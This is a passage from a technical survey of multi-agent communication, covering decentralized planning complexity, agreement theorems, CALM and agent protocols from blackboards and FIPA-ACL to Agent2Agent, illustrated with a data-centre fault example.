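This proof assumes that agents can ignore information they don't need. An ideal agent loses nothing by receiving 10,000 useless log lines, but a language model may well make more mistakes. If a real team does worse after talking, its agents are not ideal or its messages were incomplete, so the result is consistent with the theorem. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* reaches a limit similar to Tran and Kiela's for teams of agents that delegate to one another. Such a team could beat an ideal central decision-maker only if it received new information from outside.

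Without free messages, planning is much harder. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves that finding the best rules is NEXP-complete even for two agents who cannot talk. NEXP is the class of problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it always guessed correctly. No algorithm solves the hardest of them in polynomial time, and the known methods probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

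The proof uses a tiling puzzle. Two agents each receive the coordinates of a square on a huge grid, without seeing the other's square, and name a type of tile for it. They avoid a penalty only if their answers could belong to one valid tiling, so they must name the same tile if they have the same square, and a permitted pair if their squares are neighbours. To be sure of avoiding the penalty, they must agree on a tiling of the entire grid beforehand. With 20-bit coordinates, the grid has about a trillion squares, although the agents receive their coordinates in only 80 steps. If they could tell each other their squares, they would only need to choose two tiles that fit.

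The same difficulty arises in less artificial tasks. A single decision-maker can work out the best action for each series of observations separately. In a team that cannot talk, an agent's best action depends on what its partner will do, which depends on observations the agent cannot see, so the planner has to choose the agents' rules for all possible observations together. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the extra difficulty to the lack of a common belief about the state. A channel that makes all observations public would restore that common belief.

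Pynadath and Tambe work out the difficulty for different combinations of observation and message cost:

| What the agents can observe | No messages | Messages at a price | Free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole state | P | P | P |
| Their pooled observations reveal the state | NEXP | NEXP | P |
| Even their pooled observations leave doubt | NEXP | NEXP | PSPACE |
| Nobody observes anything | NP | NP | NP |

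P contains the problems solvable in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, though the known exact methods for this problem take exponential time. Allowing messages that carry a penalty doesn't make planning easier in the worst case, because the penalty may be so high that the agents never talk. However, Goldman and Zilberstein show that the problem takes only polynomial time if the robots do not affect each other's movements and have one fixed meeting point, since each can then plan its own route.

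They also examine what the messages should contain. If every message takes the same resources to send and the pooled observations reveal the state, no language is better than sending raw observations. This no longer holds when some messages take fewer resources than others. A robot might then do better to send one coordinate, or its distance from an agreed landmark. For language models, longer messages use more tokens, so a good summary can be worth more than the complete evidence.

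### The value of one message

Suppose an agent has seen $h$ and is considering a message $m$ that costs $c$. Let $R$ be the team's total future reward before subtracting message costs. The expected gain from sending is

$$\Delta = E[R \mid \text{send } m, h] - E[R \mid \text{stay silent}, h]$$

Sending a message adds $\Delta$ to the expected reward and $c$ to the costs, so the agent should speak if $\Delta > c$. If the message wouldn't change what the receiver does, $\Delta$ is zero.

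Here is an example with invented numbers. Two searchers, A and B, are looking for a fault that is in either the east or the west building. B has time to search only one building, and the team earns 10 points if B picks the right one. At first, the fault has a 60% probability of being in the east building. A then finds a clue, which raises that probability to 80% two times out of three and lowers it to 20% otherwise. The team loses 1 point for each message.

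If the clue points east, A should say nothing. The message would make B more confident, but B is going east anyway. If the clue points west and A says nothing, B searches the east building and can expect 2 points. If A sends the clue, B goes west and can expect 8. The message gains 6 points, and sending it deducts 1.

| A's rule | Expected score after message costs |
|---|---|
| Never send | 6.00 |
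| Always send | 7.00 |
| Send only if the clue points west | 7.67 |

Under the best of these rules, B can also learn from silence. If B knows the rule and hears nothing, it can infer that the clue pointed east and raise the probability from 60% to 80%. But 80% is justified only if A reliably sends the clues that point west. If A forgets to send half of them, silence should raise the probability only to 68%, and the expected score falls to 6.83, less than if A had sent everything. With these numbers, selective reporting is worse than full reporting once A fails to send more than 40% of the clues worth sending. The fault-diagnosis system that Sehgal and colleagues studied also treated silence as evidence.

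In a common special case, one agent learns that the team has reached its goal, but the others may not know. If another agent is unaware with probability $q$ and would then waste $L$ points, the rule becomes $qL > c$. Pynadath and Tambe describe STEAM, a teamwork program that uses a test of this kind. They found that it tends to send too many messages in a wide range of tasks.

Their exact test compares sending the news when an agent first learns it with never sending it. The test sums over possible futures, whose number grows roughly as (states × combined observations)$^T$ for $T$ steps. With 10 states and 4 combined observations, the sum has about 100 million terms for 5 steps and $10^{16}$ for 10.

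A language model has to estimate the value of a message instead, which requires information about what the receiver will do without it. In the payment case, the network agent has little reason to report the location of db-2 until it learns that the software agent is investigating db-2. This is another reason to let agents request information they need.

### Agreement theorems

A team also has to decide when to stop talking, and the obvious time is when everyone agrees. *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2022) restates Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two ideal agents with the same prior probabilities must assign the same probability to an event if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that both agents know the two probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

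Aumann's theorem does not explain how the agents reach agreement, but Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis gave a procedure in 1982. The agents take turns announcing their current probability, and each updates on what it hears. Aaronson notes in *The Complexity of Agreement* that if the number of possible states is finite, both agents must eventually announce the same probability.

Suppose a fault is equally likely to be in any of six racks, and Alice and Bob want the probability that it is in rack 3 or 4, which share a power supply. Alice's sensor shows only whether the fault is in racks 1–3 or 4–6. Bob's shows only whether it is in racks 1–4 or 5–6. The fault is in rack 1. Alice announces 33%. Bob learns nothing from this, because she would have announced the same number if the fault were in racks 4–6. Bob announces 50%, so Alice learns that the fault isn't in rack 5 or 6. Her estimate doesn't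 change, and she repeats 33%. Bob can now rule out rack 4, because Alice would have become certain after his announcement if the fault were there. His estimate also becomes 33%.

Aaronson asked how long such conversations can take. Two agents will agree to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after a number of messages on the order of $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$, no matter how much each of them knows. To see why, call the successive announcements $x_1, x_2, \dots$ Each speaker takes the previous announcement into account, so the average of $x_{t+1}$ over all cases with the same $x_t$ is $x_t$ itself. It follows that

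$$E[x_{t+1}^2] = E[x_t^2] + E[(x_{t+1}-x_t)^2]$$

Each time successive announcements differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $\delta$, the average square grows by at least $\delta\varepsilon^2$. It can't exceed 1, so this can happen at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ times, or 1,000 times if both $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are 0.1. Aaronson shows that two-bit messages are enough for a bound of the same order. Computation is a bigger obstacle, because Aaronson's method for agents with limited computing power takes time exponential in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$, which is a billion for the same values.

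Agents can agree without having pooled their information. In the connector example, both agents announce 50% and agree at once, although together they could have known the answer. Aaronson points out that two agents who ignore all their evidence and say 50% also agree immediately. In chained parity, agents who exchange only their preferred actions can keep agreeing on the wrong one however long they talk. A protocol that ends the discussion once everyone agrees would stop too early in each of these cases.

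The theorems assume that agents report honestly, update correctly and know what the others might have observed. Bob, for example, could interpret Alice's second 33% only because he knew which racks her sensor could tell apart. The most disputed assumption is the common prior. Copies of one language model with identical instructions may come closer to sharing a prior than two people do, but agents with different roles, documents or underlying models probably don't share one.

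Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) replaces perfect updating and a known common prior with conditions on calibration. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), agents exchange messages to construct a common prior before they start to agree. In the worst case, this first stage can take a number of steps proportional to the number of agents times the number of possible states. Aaronson's bound does not depend on how much the agents know, so assuming a common prior can avoid many steps. Once the agents have a common prior, the worst-case bound grows with the seventh power of the number of agents, so doubling the team multiplies the bound by 128.

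One of Aaronson's examples suggests a test for real agents. Bob puts the chance of an event at 5%, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90%. If both are ideal and share a prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, perhaps 85% or 95% depending on what else he knows. An agent that always moves halfway towards the last figure it heard would fail this test.

### When agents have to wait for one another

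Agents that use a shared store have to decide how long to wait for each other. If the orchestrator writes its report before the hardware agent finishes, it may have to retract a conclusion, but if it always waits for every agent, one slow agent delays the whole team. A theorem from distributed computing, the study of programs that run on several machines, shows when waiting is unavoidable.

It is called CALM, for "consistency as logical monotonicity", and Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, give an accessible account. A program $P$ is monotonic if additional input never removes anything from its output:

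$$S \subseteq T \;\Rightarrow\; P(S) \subseteq P(T)$$

According to the theorem, a program can run on several machines without coordination and still produce a consistent result if and only if it is monotonic. A result is consistent if it does not depend on the order in which messages arrive. Coordination means the extra messages and waiting needed to establish, for example, that none of the machines has anything left to report. Even without coordination, the machines may have to exchange data.

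In the payment case, the hardware agent can post "rack 7 has lost its fans" at once, because no later finding about another rack will make it false. But an agent must be sure it has heard about every rack before it posts "only rack 7 has lost its fans", because one late report could refute that claim.

Programmers can sometimes record a retraction as an addition. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe Amazon's shopping cart, where servers may receive the same requests in different orders. Each server keeps a growing set of added items and a growing set of deleted items, and the servers can merge these sets without waiting. At checkout, however, a server might not yet have received the last deletion. One solution is to list all earlier updates in the checkout message, so that the server can wait for any that are missing. Agents could likewise withdraw a finding by adding an entry that marks it as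 withdrawn, and a request for the final report could list the entries that the orchestrator must read first.

*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem beyond database queries and shows which decisions need coordination. In an election with three voters, for example, two votes for the same candidate settle the result, so nobody needs to wait for the third. But declaring a final "no majority" after two different votes requires closing the polls. A participant with the sole right to make a decision need not coordinate with anyone, which is an argument for giving each file or final judgement a single owner.

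A consistent result can still be wrong. An early vote for the new software would give the same wrong result in whatever order the votes arrived.

For language-model agents, CALM is mostly an analogy. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, applies it informally to a study by Ou and colleagues, in which travel-planning agents shared a notebook that they could only add to. With the notebook and an orchestrator, the team's plans passed 25% of the time, against 7.5% for a single agent. Meiklejohn argues that the notebook worked without elaborate coordination because agents could not retract anything. That is plausible, but the study did not test it, because none of the set-ups Meiklejohn describes let agents edit the notebook. *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (2026) formally connects CALM to types of organisational task, with AI systems in mind, but it covers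 what a task requires rather than how language models behave.

The distinction applies more directly to the software around the models. *S-Bus* (2026), a system for sharing state between agents, merges purely additive text automatically and checks for conflicts only between entries that exclude one another. But a successful merge doesn't guarantee that the contents make sense. In *CodeCRDT* (2025), coding agents' simultaneous edits always merged automatically, yet an inspection of 60 of the 600 runs found duplicate declarations, mismatched types and similar conflicts. How often such conflicts occur is unclear, because the reported overall rate of 5–10% is hard to reconcile with the reported rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones.

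There are two more reasons to be cautious about applying CALM to language-model agents. CALM assumes that a program's output depends only on which facts it has received, but a language model may draw different conclusions when it reads the same entries in a different order. The proof also assumes that messages can take any length of time to arrive. *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) shows that when machines work in synchronised rounds and broadcast their messages, some non-monotonic programs count as coordination-free too. Many language-model teams communicate in rounds, so their agents already wait for one another.

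### Assumptions that language models might break

Some of these assumptions are about individual agents, and others are about the whole team. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that messages can drift in meaning from round to round without an obvious error at any step. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* shows that agents whose probabilities are each consistent can contradict one another when combined. For example, one agent might give a 70% chance that hardware was the sole cause, and another a 60% chance that software was. The table lists signs of failure experimenters can look for.

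| Assumption | Result that needs it | Sign that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| All agents pursue the same reward | The decision model | An agent completes its own part at the team's expense |
| Agents remember everything and disregard what is useless | Free, complete sharing cannot hurt | Accuracy falls when agents receive more true information |
| Messages arrive intact and keep their meaning | The decision model | A finding changes as agents pass it on |
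| The sender can predict what the receiver will do | The rule for sending a message | Agents repeat shared evidence and omit decisive findings |
| Agents share a prior and know what others could have observed | Agreement theorems | Agents keep disagreeing, or misread each other's estimates |
| Reports are honest and exact | Agreement theorems | Stated probabilities do not match how often the outcome occurs |
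| Agents update correctly | Agreement theorems | Agents move towards the last speaker whatever their own evidence |
| The order of the facts does not matter | CALM | The same entries in a different order lead to a different answer |

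## Written protocols: from blackboards to Agent2Agent

Engineers can't rely on the theory's assumption that agents understand every message as the sender meant it, particularly when different people wrote the agents. Since the 1970s, engineers have therefore put the rules in writing. A specification shows what its designers thought agents had to agree on in advance, and what they were willing to leave open.

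### Blackboards and contracts

The blackboard, the oldest of these designs, is a shared store where specialist programs post partial solutions for others to build on. The best-known early example is Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s. Its blackboard had several levels, from short sounds through syllables and words to whole phrases. Each entry was a hypothesis, for example that the word between 0.9 and 1.3 seconds is "rack". Each entry also had a credibility rating and links to the entries that supported it.

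Each specialist consisted of a condition and an action. When a new group of syllables appeared, it met the condition of the word specialist, which was added to the list of those waiting to run. A scheduler estimated which waiting specialist would contribute most and ran that one. The word specialist might post both "rack" and "rank", with different ratings. A grammar specialist might then find that only "rack" fitted the words on either side, and post a phrase that contained it. Rival hypotheses could stay on the board together until the evidence favoured one of them.

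On a blackboard, the payment team would not have to work out who needs which finding. The software agent posts that the failed payments are waiting for db-2. The network agent responds when an entry names a machine, so it posts the machine's rack. That entry triggers the hardware agent, which posts the state of the fans. This works only if the designers foresaw that a machine name should prompt a search for its rack. The agents must also use the same levels and rating scale, which is easy to arrange when one team writes all the agents.

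Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, started from a different problem: a machine has a task and must find another machine that can do it. Smith's solution resembles a call for tenders, and the demonstration was a network of sensors. With the payment team, it might go like this:

1. The orchestrator announces a task to everyone: find any cooling failures between 13:30 and 14:10. The announcement also gives the conditions for bidding (access to rack sensors), what a bid must contain (the racks covered and the time between readings) and a deadline.
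2. Agents that qualify compare the announcement with others they have received and bid on the tasks that suit them best. One agent covers racks 1–6 with a reading every ten seconds, and another covers racks 5–12 with a reading every minute.
3. The orchestrator knows that db-2 is in rack 7, so it awards the contract to the second agent.
4. The second agent does the work, perhaps after subcontracting part of it, and sends a report.

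*Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) presents this as negotiation because the manager chooses among bids and the bidders choose among announcements. No central program needs a record of what every machine can do.

Most messages in a contract net are about who will do the work. Under a contract, findings appear only in the report, and its content depends on what the manager asked for. Smith also included an information message for passing on data without a contract, but agents had to decide for themselves when to use it.

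### Messages with a defined meaning

In the early 1990s, researchers tried to standardise the messages themselves. Their first widely known language was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, followed with its Agent Communication Language, FIPA-ACL, completed in 2002. Both languages separate a message's content from its performative, the act the sender performs by sending it, such as informing, asking or proposing. FIPA defined 22 performatives, including one for opening a contract net and one for replying that the agent did not understand a message.

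In FIPA-ACL, the network agent could report the location of db-2 like this:

```
(inform
  :sender          (agent-identifier :name network-agent)
  :receiver        (set (agent-identifier :name software-agent))
  :content         "((located-in db-2 rack-7))"
  :language        fipa-sl
  :ontology        data-centre
  :in-reply-to     question-17
  :conversation-id payments-1405)
```

| Field | What it tells the receiver |
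|---|---|
| `inform` | The sender is stating a fact, not asking or proposing |
| `sender`, `receiver` | Who is speaking to whom. A message can have several receivers |
| `content` | The finding itself |
| `language` | The grammar of the content, here FIPA's own logical language |
| `ontology` | The vocabulary that defines terms such as `located-in` |
| `in-reply-to` | The earlier question that this message answers |
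| `conversation-id` | The discussion to which it belongs |

FIPA also defined in logic when an agent may use each performative. If $i$ is the sender, $j$ the receiver and $\varphi$ the fact, the condition for `inform` is

$$B_i\varphi \;\wedge\; \neg B_i(\mathit{Bif}_j\varphi \vee \mathit{Uif}_j\varphi)$$

$B_i\varphi$ means the sender believes the fact. The rest means the sender does not think the receiver already has an opinion about it, whether firm ($\mathit{Bif}$) or uncertain ($\mathit{Uif}$). The intended effect, $B_j\varphi$, is that the receiver comes to believe it. If the network agent thinks the software agent wrongly believes db-2 is elsewhere, it should use `disconfirm` instead of `inform`. The rule forbids telling colleagues what they already know, but it doesn't require an agent to share information they lack.

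The objection to these definitions is that nobody outside an agent can check what it believes. If the network agent says that db-2 is in rack 7 while its records list rack 9, it has broken the standard. An observer who sees only the messages cannot tell, and an engineer who reads the program may not find anything that counts as a belief. The problem is no easier with a language model, because it is unclear which internal state would count as a belief.

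*G2CP* (2026), which proposes a newer agent language, credits Munindar Singh with the best-known alternative. Singh argued that a message should get its meaning from public commitments instead of private mental states. When the network agent sends the message above, it commits itself to the claim that db-2 is in rack 7. Anyone with the message and the floor plan can check the claim, regardless of what the agent believed. Others later worked out how such commitments are created, transferred and ended, and built protocols from them.

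An agent's commitment to a statement covers only what it has said, not findings it keeps to itself. To cover those, the agent would have to make a conditional commitment beforehand, such as "if a fan stops, I will report it within a minute". An outsider with the sensor log could then detect omissions as well as false reports. However, somebody still has to decide which events these commitments should cover.

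FIPA's standards saw little commercial use, and the usual explanation is that they demanded too much work. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, a survey of 18 protocols, blame the standards' dependence on hand-built ontologies, which took a lot of effort to maintain and fitted poorly with ordinary web services. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) adds that the `ontology` field was only a label, so if two companies used different vocabularies, it would reveal the mismatch but offer no way to resolve it. These explanations are plausible, but they come from researchers who want to make the case for something new, and neither paper presents data on why companies didn't adopt the standards.

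Language models remove part of the burden because they can read "db-2 sits in rack 7" without a formal definition of "sits in". But if the company has two machine rooms, each with a rack 7, the sentence is ambiguous, and a model may guess the wrong rack where a strict program would have reported an error.

### One finding through Agent2Agent

Agent2Agent (A2A) is the main current standard for communication between agents built by different organisations. According to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026), the company announced it on 9 April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* (Ghumare, 2026) dates the final version 1.0 to 12 March 2026 and the project's move to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation, to 17 August 2026.

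The central principle of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is opaque execution. Agents work together through the abilities they declare and the information they exchange, without having to reveal their reasoning, plans, memory or tools. This suits companies that want to sell an agent's services without showing how it works, but it also limits what a supervisor can see.

Suppose again that the rack sensors belong to the company that runs the data centre, and that the hardware agent now does too. The shop's orchestrator is the client, which sends requests, and the hardware agent is the server, which carries them out.

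The orchestrator begins with the hardware agent's Agent Card, a public file that describes an agent's abilities and how to reach it. The file is always named `agent-card.json` and kept at a fixed place on the company's domain. It must contain a name, a description, a version number, a list of addresses in order of preference, the optional features the agent supports, the formats it accepts and returns, and its skills. One skill here might be "cooling history", described as "reports fan and temperature events for a given rack and period". The orchestrator uses such descriptions to decide whether to ask the agent. The card doesn't include the agent's findings, so the orchestrator can't learn from it that the fans have stopped.

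The orchestrator now sends a message: "Did any equipment that cools db-2 fail between 13:30 and 14:10?" A message has an identifier, a role and one or more parts. Each part holds exactly one of text, the raw bytes of a file, a link to a file, or structured data. The role here is "user" because A2A uses that word for the client, even when the client is an agent.

A server may answer a simple question with a message. For longer work it creates a task, a record with its own identifier and a current state. The orchestrator has asked for streaming, so it first receives the task and then every update as it happens, in the order in which the server produced them. (It could instead check back from time to time, or give the server an address for notifications.) The states are as follows:

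| Group | States in version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Under way | `TASK_STATE_SUBMITTED`, `TASK_STATE_WORKING` |
| Paused | `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED`, `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` |
| Finished | `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`, `TASK_STATE_FAILED`, `TASK_STATE_CANCELED`, `TASK_STATE_REJECTED` |
| Unknown | `TASK_STATE_UNSPECIFIED` |

The hardware agent doesn't know where db-2 is, so it sets the task to `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` and attaches the question "Which rack holds db-2?" The orchestrator asks the network agent and sends back the answer, "rack 7", with the same task identifier. The hardware agent then resumes work and finds the event in its log.

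It returns the finding as an artifact, the A2A term for something that a task has produced. In the stream, the update looks like this:

```json
{
  "artifactUpdate": {
    "taskId": "task-81",
    "contextId": "payments-1405",
    "artifact": {
      "artifactId": "cooling-1",
      "name": "Cooling events, rack 7",
      "parts": [{
        "data": {"component": "fans", "event": "stopped", "time": "13:58"},
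        "mediaType": "application/json"
      }]
    },
    "lastChunk": true
  }
}
```

The `contextId` groups related tasks, and `lastChunk` marks the end of an artifact that the server may have sent in pieces. The sender chooses everything inside `data`. A2A does not define `component` or `event`, so the two companies have to agree separately on what they mean or rely on the receiving model to interpret them. The task then changes to `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED` and the stream closes.

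Under the Agent2Agent specification, implementers should return results as artifacts and should not rely on messages to deliver critical information. If the hardware agent mentions the minor warnings from racks 3 and 12 in a progress message and the connection drops, the orchestrator may never receive the message, and the server is not required to keep it in the task's history. A language model should therefore put important observations in an artifact rather than in a progress note.

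A finished task accepts no more messages. To ask whether the fans had given trouble before, the orchestrator must start a new task, which can refer to the old one. If the hardware agent later discovers that its clock was six minutes slow, it has no standard operation for correcting the finished task. In A2A the client starts every exchange. To volunteer a correction, or to warn of dead fans at 13:58 before being asked, the hardware agent would have to act as a client itself and open a task with one of the shop's agents, whereas on a blackboard it could have posted the message directly.

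Much of what developers wrote about A2A in 2025 no longer matches these names. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, the second part of Ghumare's guide, lists the differences, including these:

| In guides from 2025 | In version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Card file called `agent.json` | `agent-card.json` (since July 2025) |
| One `url` in the card | `supportedInterfaces`, an ordered list |
| Method `message/send` | `SendMessage` |
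| State `working` | `TASK_STATE_WORKING` |
| A part labelled `"kind": "text"` | No label. The field's own name, such as `text` or `data`, shows the type |

An old program that waits for `completed` will not recognise `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`. Clients therefore have to state their protocol version with each request, and a server must treat a request without one as version 0.3. The project's own JavaScript toolkit did not reach version 1.0 until 22 July 2026, four months after the specification.

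### Neighbouring standards

Developers often mention A2A together with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. MCP connects an agent to tools and data. The hardware agent might use MCP to query the sensor database and then A2A to report the result to the shop. The two standards mostly complement each other, though an agent can also present itself as a tool that callers may reach through MCP.

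| Protocol | Origin | What it is for | How it could help with the news about the fans |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Anthropic, 2024 | Giving an agent access to tools and data | The hardware agent gets the sensor readings |
| A2A | Google, 2025 | Handing a task to another agent | The hardware agent returns an artifact |
| ACP (Agent Communication Protocol) | IBM, 2025 | Messages between agents | Merged into A2A in August 2025 |
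| ANP (Agent Network Protocol) | An open-source community | Finding and identifying agents without a central registry | The agents establish who they are dealing with before they talk |
| NLIP (Natural Language Interaction Protocol) | Ecma International, a standards body, 2025 | A common format for exchanges in natural language | The hardware agent sends a sentence in a standard envelope |

More than one protocol is called ACP. IBM's merged into A2A, while Yuan and colleagues describe another from a group called AgentUnion.

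Yuan and colleagues sort the functions of a protocol into three layers. The first carries messages between agents, the second gives them a common structure, and the third ensures that both sides interpret them the same way. Most of the 18 protocols handle the first two well but offer little for the third, so developers have to put the missing rules into prompts and custom code that another company's agent will not share. *A Layered Protocol Architecture* reaches the same conclusion about A2A, MCP and NLIP, which standardise the envelope of a message but leave its meaning to the agents.

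That judgement is slightly too harsh on A2A. Yuan and colleagues use the example of an agent that is told to book a flight to Springfield and has no built-in way to ask which Springfield. Under A2A, it can set the task to `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` and ask, as the hardware agent did about the rack. But the standard has no rule for when an agent should ask, so an agent that assumes Springfield, Illinois, and books the flight complies just as fully.

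### Sharing what would change a decision

*Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) goes further than these standards in specifying what agents tell one another. Each agent sends its decision along with its sensitivities, meaning how the decision would change if conditions changed. In a supply chain, an agent might report that it is ordering 120 units, but would order 15 more if demand rose by 10% and 5 fewer if its supplier had more capacity.

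The agents work in rounds. Each one receives its neighbours' decisions and sensitivities, makes its own decision, and then updates a few coordination variables, such as a target for its stock:

$$\theta_i^{t+1} = \theta_i^t + \mathrm{Agg}_{j \in N_i}(s_j^t)$$

Here $\theta_i^t$ holds agent $i$'s coordination variables in round $t$, $N_i$ is the set of its neighbours, and $s_j^t$ is what neighbour $j$ reports about its sensitivities. $\mathrm{Agg}$ combines the reports into one adjustment, and can be a numerical rule, such as an average, or a language model that reads reports written as sentences. If the agents must all settle on the same value, the protocol can also take the median of their variables, so that one extreme agent cannot change the result much.

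Suppose three people are choosing a cinema ticket and the current proposal is $20. They report sensitivities to the price of −0.8, −0.5 and +0.1, where a negative number means a higher price would make them less satisfied. The average is −0.4. If the rule multiplies the average by 5 and adds the result to the current price, the next proposal is $18.

Chopra and colleagues tested the protocol in three simulations, all with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024:

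- In the Beer Game, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer each see only their own stock and their neighbour's orders. When customer demand doubled in round 4, the new protocol cut the total cost over 20 rounds from $7,300 to $4,251. Orders settled within 3–4 rounds instead of more than 10. Sensitivities in words did somewhat better than numerical ones, which gave a cost of $4,680.
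- In a fishing simulation with 12 competing companies, sharing sensitivities kept the fishery above a critical level for two seasons longer. It delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.
- When 20 agents had to agree on the time and price of a film, 70–75% came to support one proposal, against at most 35% in the comparison group.

The comparison group in all three is called "A2A", but it did not test the A2A specification. Its agents exchanged decisions and free-form explanations, while the specification would also let them put sensitivities into a message part. The protocol gave agents both extra information and a rule for combining it, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Each setting had only three to five trials, and all agents were honest and acted synchronously.

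Sensitivities might still help agents share local findings. The software agent could say, "I blame the new software, but I would change my mind if db-2's rack had a fault before 14:00." This tells the hardware agent which of its 50,000 readings to look at. Normally a sender has to guess whether a message will change what the receiver does, but here the receiver has said in advance what would. Chopra and colleagues' simulations concern quantities and preferences, so whether this would help a team find a hidden cause remains untested.

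### What the standards leave open

The format requirements of A2A version 1.0 do not ensure that a reply is useful. Suppose three versions of the hardware agent receive the same question about rack 7 and all meet those requirements. The first returns "the fans stopped at 13:58", the only reply that gives the team what it needs. The second returns "three racks report warnings". The third finds the failure, marks the task as completed and returns nothing, which is allowed because a task does not have to have artifacts. Sehgal and colleagues found this kind of omission.

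A2A also has no standard field for the sender's confidence. The hardware agent could add `"confidence": 0.7` to its data, but the orchestrator would have to guess whether this means a 70% chance that the fans stopped or a 70% chance that the fans caused the failure. As Dietrich's result shows, the orchestrator would also need the starting point behind the number before combining it with another agent's. The specification allows extensions for this, and one of its examples attaches sources to a claim, but both agents must support the extension. Otherwise, the receiver will normally ignore the extra fields unless the other agent has declared the extension mandatory.

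A third gap is that the standard has no rule for resolving conflicts between reports. If a building-management agent reports that cooling in rack 7 was normal, the orchestrator is left with two completed tasks whose artifacts are incompatible. The standard also doesn't help the orchestrator notice when two reports rest on the same sensor. An agent can use message identifiers to discard a message it has received twice, but two agents that read the same sensor will send messages with different identifiers.

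The earlier designs answered some of these questions, as the table shows.

| Design | Which finding to send | How sure the sender is | How to merge conflicting findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackboard (Hearsay-II) | One that follows from new entries, by conditions the designers wrote | A rating on every entry | Rivals stay on the board, and ratings and links help decide |
| Contract net | Whatever the manager's task asks for | No fixed rule | The manager decides |
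| FIPA-ACL | Only facts the sender believes and thinks the receiver lacks | The content can express it | No general rule |
| A2A 1.0 | The server decides | No standard field | The client decides |
| Ripple Effect Protocol | A decision and its sensitivities, every round | No fixed rule | A rule for combining them, with an optional median |

Hearsay-II, the oldest design, is the most fully specified, probably because one group wrote all its specialists and could impose a single rating scale on them, whereas A2A is for companies that may know nothing about one another's agents. Each added rule would make A2A harder to adopt, and FIPA's experience suggests that a standard can require too much. A team whose agents all belong to one company has less reason to accept A2A's gaps, since it can use A2A to carry messages and add its own rules for their content.

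Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, looked for rules on collective decisions. In June 2026 they compared the specifications of MCP, A2A, ACP, ANP and ERC-8004, a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain. They checked for six things: rules on membership, structured debate, voting, a record of dissent, referral to a human, and a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. None of the five had voting, a record of dissent or referral to a human. Each item earned two points for full support and one for partial support. ACP and ERC-8004 scored highest, with 2 out of 12 each, while MCP and A2A each scored 1 and ANP scored 0.

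A missing record of dissent could do harm in the payment case. The software and network agents might blame the new software while the hardware agent, which has the decisive evidence, disagrees. A2A can carry that disagreement as text, but it does not require an orchestrator to include it in the final report, and another company's software would have no standard place to find the disagreement.

The totals are less informative. Most of these protocols were never meant for group decisions, and each A2A task has only one client and one server, so there is no group to vote. Some of the classifications are also strict. Kang and Diponegoro mark referral to a human as absent from A2A because the standard does not define when it should happen. But A2A's designers had tasks with human involvement in mind, and `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` can pause the work until a person answers. ACP's points depend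 on describing it as a negotiation language with message types such as "propose" and "counter", and IBM's ACP had already been part of A2A for ten months.

Extensions could fill these gaps in A2A without a new version. Kang and Diponegoro found four official example extensions, none of which dealt with governance. They expected the gap to narrow considerably within 6–12 months. A standard field for votes or dissent would make such procedures easier to share between companies, but experiments are needed to show whether the procedures lead to better answers.

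### Declared supporters and actual use

The most quoted figure for A2A is its number of supporting organisations, which the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) put at more than 150 in April 2026. The project repeated the figure in August in *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). The same announcement names Google, Amazon and Microsoft as cloud providers with built-in support, and supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms as areas where companies use A2A in production. It gives no figures for users, agents or tasks. An organisation can support a standard by joining the project or adding it to a product, even if its customers never use it.

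The best independent count is much lower. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, checked 36.1 million registered domains for Agent Cards and found 310 valid ones, about one per 116,000 domains.

More than 310 A2A agents may exist, because a company that uses A2A between its own departments has no reason to publish a card on the open internet, and clients can also get cards from private registries or their own settings. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues took their list of domains from a web crawl whose label dates it to early 2026, around the time version 1.0 appeared, and accepted only cards with all the fields that version requires. A card in the older format, with a single `url` instead of a list of interfaces, would probably have failed. On the other hand, a valid card doesn't show that anybody has ever sent the agent a task. The standard's most ambitious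 purpose was to let companies offer agents to strangers, and the count is good evidence that few do, but it is little guide to private use.

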